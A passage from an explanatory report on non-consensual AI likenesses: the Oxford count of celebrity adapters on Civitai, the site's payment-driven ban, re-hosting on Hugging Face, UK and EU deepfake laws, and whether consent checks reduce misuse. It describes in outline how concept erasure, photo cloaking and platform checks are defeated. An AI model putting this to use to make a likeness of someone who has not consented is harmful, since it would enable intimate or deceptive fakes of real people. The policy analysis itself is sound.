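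Wu advises using a clear, front-facing picture and keeping clips to 10 to 30 seconds, partly because short clips hide faults in the animation. HeyGen's hosted system also copies a person's mannerisms, so hosted video tools probably still produce visibly better results than this workflow.

In speech, a requester who can't get a withheld model seems to lose little by using an open one. PatientDesk withheld the weights of Alania-2, its Turkish cloning model, but most of that model's training audio came from VoxCPM2, a larger model that anyone can download. Saygili and colleagues found that VoxCPM2 sounded more natural than Alania-2 by an automatic measure and was better at cloning a voice from an English recording. The clones that often passed the speaker comparison in Hong and colleagues' test also came from open-source systems.

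It's hard to say from this how many months open models trail hosted ones. Benchmarks mostly measure picture quality or speech clarity, but the colleague's concern is whether her manager would believe a 20-second clip on a phone. An open model can be well behind the best hosted one and still make a clip that convincing.

### The Oxford study of downloadable adapters

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted the publicly downloadable models of real people at the end of 2024. They drew two samples, and press coverage tends to mix up the results from the two.

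| | First sample | Second sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where | Civitai | Civitai and Hugging Face |
| How they chose models | Every model with the tag "Celebrity" | Models named after Stable Diffusion or Flux, above a minimum number of downloads |
| Size | 34,439 | 15,349 |
| How they identified real people | By the tag, after an initial look | By hand, from names and descriptions |
| Models of real people | Nearly all | About 2,080 |
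| Share depicting women | 97 of the 100 most downloaded | 96% |

The models in the first sample had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and 80% were tagged as LoRAs. Monthly uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open image model, and were still growing in December, when there were almost 2,400. By that month, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted identifiable people.

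Most of the top 100 models depicted actresses or musicians, but those 100 accounted for only about 10% of all downloads. The rest averaged around 390 downloads each. Demand was therefore spread over thousands of people, some of them barely famous. More than 1,000 models had an Instagram tag, and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers.

The study probably undercounts models of real people, since uploaders could leave the tag off or share files privately. It also gives little evidence of how people used the models. Someone who downloads a model may generate thousands of pictures or none, and the researchers generated none themselves, for ethical reasons. They judged sexual purpose from labels, such as "sexy", which appeared on 14.5% of the first sample, but Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to hide that purpose. None of the descriptions they examined suggested that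 the person depicted had consented.

A woman whose coworker trains an adapter of her wouldn't appear in these figures, because the coworker has no reason to publish it under "Celebrity", or anywhere else. The nearest evidence comes from a Civitai feature that let users offer a reward, or bounty, for a model they wanted. Most of these requests were for celebrities and influencers, but 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one for a private person with no significant public presence online.

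### Civitai's ban and the payment companies

When the Oxford researchers collected their data, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them. Uploaders could share such a model as long as the portrait they advertised it with was not suggestive.

Payment companies changed Civitai's handling of real people's likenesses faster than the site's own principles had. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai first stopped uploaders from earning money on these likenesses and made such content harder to find. Its card processor was not satisfied and dropped the site. From 23 May 2025, users could no longer pay by card for new memberships or for Buzz, the currency they spent on generating pictures, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

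On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site was removing all models and images of real people, famous or private, even if the content was innocent. The site said specialist payment companies required the change before they would continue talks, and that it had to finish that week. It also cited new regulation in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

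The rule is much broader than the laws on sexual deepfakes, and would cover an adapter for putting the colleague in a business suit. It also prevents people from sharing adapters of themselves, the same defect as in OpenAI's old ban on all realistic faces. A payment company has little reason to care about that defect, since it wants to avoid scandal rather than find out who consented.

### Where the files went

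Civitai let uploaders retrieve their models for a short time before deleting them. Many users and creators moved to a similar site, Tensor.Art. By July 2025, Tensor.Art was also restricting depictions of real celebrities, again under pressure from payment processors.

Others organised an archive of the banned models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, a much larger repository for AI models of all kinds. That is about 15% of the number the Oxford researchers had counted on Civitai, so most were not found on Hugging Face, though they may have gone to places that reporters didn't find. Copies that people had already downloaded still work.

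At the time of the Oxford study, Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. This written policy was stricter than Civitai's, but the company seemed to act mainly when content was reported. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* criticised the company for failing to live up to its stated ethics. Transformer's follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, reports that most of the users in the first investigation still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their content was gone. New models had also appeared, including some of senior American politicians.

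Re-hosted models can attract users. In the Oxford data, fewer than 200 models of real people on Hugging Face received about 78,000 downloads a month in total. Some of those downloads may have been automated, but the figure is too high to assume that nobody uses the models.

### Changing the model or the photograph

A developer can fully preserve a consent check only by keeping control of the model and never publishing its weights. It has to make that choice before release, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The effect on misuse also depends on what other developers have released.

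A developer can remove captioned pictures of famous people before training, so that the model can't draw a senator from a name alone. A user can still supply the face with a reference photograph or an adapter. The filter doesn't protect a private person, such as a user's colleague, whose face wasn't in the training data. Removing sexual pictures is more useful because it makes the model less able to generate nude images of anyone. Someone can still add that ability with another adapter, and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes complete prevention difficult.

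**Removing a concept after training.** A developer can also retrain a model so that the name "Jane Smith" produces the same result as "a woman". This takes much less work than filtering the data and training again. But it mostly cuts the link between the name and the face, so other inputs may still produce the face. Researchers have recovered erased concepts by searching for such inputs, without changing the weights. An attacker with the weights can also restore her likeness in perhaps 15 minutes by training an adapter on images of her.

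**Altering photographs.** The colleague could instead protect her own pictures. Software changes each pixel slightly, by an amount she can hardly see, so that a model's internal description of the picture moves as far as possible from the true one. If *x* is the photograph, *d* the change and *E* the part of the model that computes the description, the software looks for

the *d* that maximises |*E*(*x* + *d*) − *E*(*x*)|, with no pixel changing by more than a fixed amount.

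The software has to calculate *d* against a particular *E*, so a newer model may respond differently. Resizing or compressing the picture, as social networks routinely do, can also weaken the effect. In tests on artists' work, researchers found that simple processing such as upscaling defeated much of the protection.

The requester can also choose which photograph to use. If the protection works on 90% of her pictures and he tries 20, the chance that it works on all 20 is about 12% (0.9^20, assuming independent failures). She can't protect the staff photograph her employer took, or anything friends posted years ago.

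### Hosts and app stores

Hosts can do more about adapters than about photographs of strangers, because an adapter usually has the person's name in its title. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts require uploaders to declare whether the person consented and provide evidence. An enrolment record would be good evidence, and would let people share their own likeness if they want to.

The researchers also suggest banning prolific uploaders. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the 34,439 models, almost 3%, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Banning a few dozen accounts might therefore remove a large share of the supply, at least until their owners opened new ones. Hosts can enforce a rule when they want to. The researchers found no models for photorealistic pictures of children on Civitai, which had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse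 material.

App stores are a weaker control. Apple and Google can remove an app that advertises undressing people, but some face-swapping apps that look harmless can do the same thing. Removing an app also doesn't affect websites or downloaded models.

### Britain's ban on nudification tools

The UK now punishes both the person who makes a sexual deepfake and the person who supplies the tool. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or asking someone else to, has been a crime since 6 February 2026, according to Richard Nelson LLP's *Sharing images without consent*. Parliament passed that law the previous summer, and Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* says the Grok scandal prompted the government to bring it into force.

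The offence covering tools followed on 29 June. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person commits a crime by making, adapting, supplying or offering a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which is broad enough to include an adapter file. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider, in all the circumstances, that the thing was for that use, so prosecutors don't have to prove what the maker intended.

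An adapter of a named actress with "nsfw" in its description would probably meet this test. A general image model probably wouldn't, and an adapter that its maker advertises with ordinary portraits might or might not. The maker has a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without the depicted person's consent. A hosted service could cite its filters and consent checks as such steps. It's less clear what someone who publishes only the model file could cite.

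A host that stores a user's file commits the offence only if it knows what the file is and doesn't remove it promptly. A site like Hugging Face therefore has a strong reason to act on reports but less reason to search for such files itself. The offence also doesn't cover simply possessing a tool. The parallel offence for generators of child abuse images does cover possession, with a maximum sentence of five years, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

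The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the new offence only on 15 October, so it is too early to judge the offence by convictions. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymous accounts, data held by platforms and international borders have already complicated investigations into pictures made with Grok. Data is even harder to obtain when someone uses a downloaded model, because no platform has a record of the request and the evidence may exist only on the requester's own computer.

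### The European ban

According to the conditions quoted in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the EU's December ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes applies to a provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market, in two cases. Either such images are the system's intended purpose, or they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

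How much the ban affects open-weight models may depend on those last words. Training an adapter changes what a model can do, so a developer could call it a significant modification. But loading an adapter someone else has trained takes a few clicks, and a regulator could reasonably say that a developer should foresee this. Switching off a filter is even easier. No court or regulator seems to have settled the point yet.

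The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, list data cleaning, refusal training and output filters among the possible safeguards. Under the recitals, what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse depends on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. A developer that can't reach the copies on people's computers will presumably face lighter duties than one running a website. The recitals also provide that a system whose purpose is intimate images should be distributed in ways that allow the provider to reliably collect and prove the depicted person's consent. That comes close to requiring enrolment, but only for this kind of service.

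The ban also covers use, but only by a deployer who intends to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so someone who requests such material at home may fall outside it and face only their own country's criminal law.

The maximum fines are also lower for the companies most likely to offend. Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover, not the higher. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business.

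Like the European ban, the British offences do not cover the resignation video, so the requester can lawfully download every tool he needs to make it.

### Are checks pointless if alternatives exist?

One argument for dropping consent checks on hosted services is that they are pointless, because anyone who wants a likeness can make it with an open model. On this view, a check only moves the misuse elsewhere, while honest users lose time, hand over biometric data and are sometimes wrongly refused.

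The first step is nearly true, at least for short clips. The second assumes that everyone who meets a refusal goes elsewhere. Suppose, purely for illustration, that hosted services produce 60 of every 100 harmful likenesses and that checks stop 90% of those, or 54. If half of the people stopped give up and half make the same thing elsewhere, 27 come back. The total is then

40 + 6 + 27 = 73,

a fall of 27%. In general, if hosted services account for a share *h* of misuse, checks stop a share *s* of that, and a share *d* of what they stop moves elsewhere, misuse falls by *h* × *s* × (1 − *d*). With *s* at 90%, this gives:

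| Share of misuse on hosted services | 20% moves elsewhere | 50% moves elsewhere | 90% moves elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 22% fall | 14% fall | 3% fall |
| 60% | 43% fall | 27% fall | 5% fall |
| 90% | 65% fall | 41% fall | 8% fall |

Checks are pointless only near the right-hand column, so the argument depends on how many people move.

No one seems to have directly measured how many people will generate pictures or train adapters themselves, but indirect evidence from Civitai suggests that many won't. The models on the site were free to download, yet enough users bought Buzz to generate pictures on Civitai's machines that losing card payments forced the site to change its rules. Others offered bounties for someone else to train an adapter. Most people seem to use what a small number of skilled or patient people have made, since 2,804 uploaders supplied 14.9 million downloads,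 an average of more than 5,000 each.

This barrier is falling. To follow Wu's workflow, a user copies two projects, installs their supporting software and runs a few commands. That would have put off most office workers a few years ago, but an AI assistant can now guide a beginner through it. Single-photo models also remove the need to train an adapter, which was the hardest part.

Consent checks probably prevent more impulsive misuse than planned misuse. A pupil with a passing idea of making a fake nude of a classmate may well lose interest if an app refuses, but a man with a long grudge against a former partner will spend an evening looking for a tool that does not check. Planned misuse may also do more harm per picture.

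Moving to a model run at home can increase the harm, because there is no longer any filter, watermark or account record, and each further picture costs almost nothing. If the people who move in the example make twice as many harmful likenesses as before, the 27 become 54 and the whole benefit disappears. Counting pictures overstates that loss somewhat, because the tenth fake of the same woman in the same folder usually adds less harm than the first.

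A bigger weakness in the 27% figure is that it assumes every hosted service checks. Suppose only one does, and it handles 20 of the 100 harmful likenesses. It stops 18 of them, but switching to a competitor takes a minute and no skill, so perhaps 90% of the people it stops do so. Misuse then falls by less than 2%. The argument from alternatives is therefore fairly strong for a company deciding alone, mostly because people can use other websites. If a law or a payment company applies the same rule to all of those websites, only the harder route of running a model oneself is left, which is why Tensor.Art's restrictions mattered after Civitai's.
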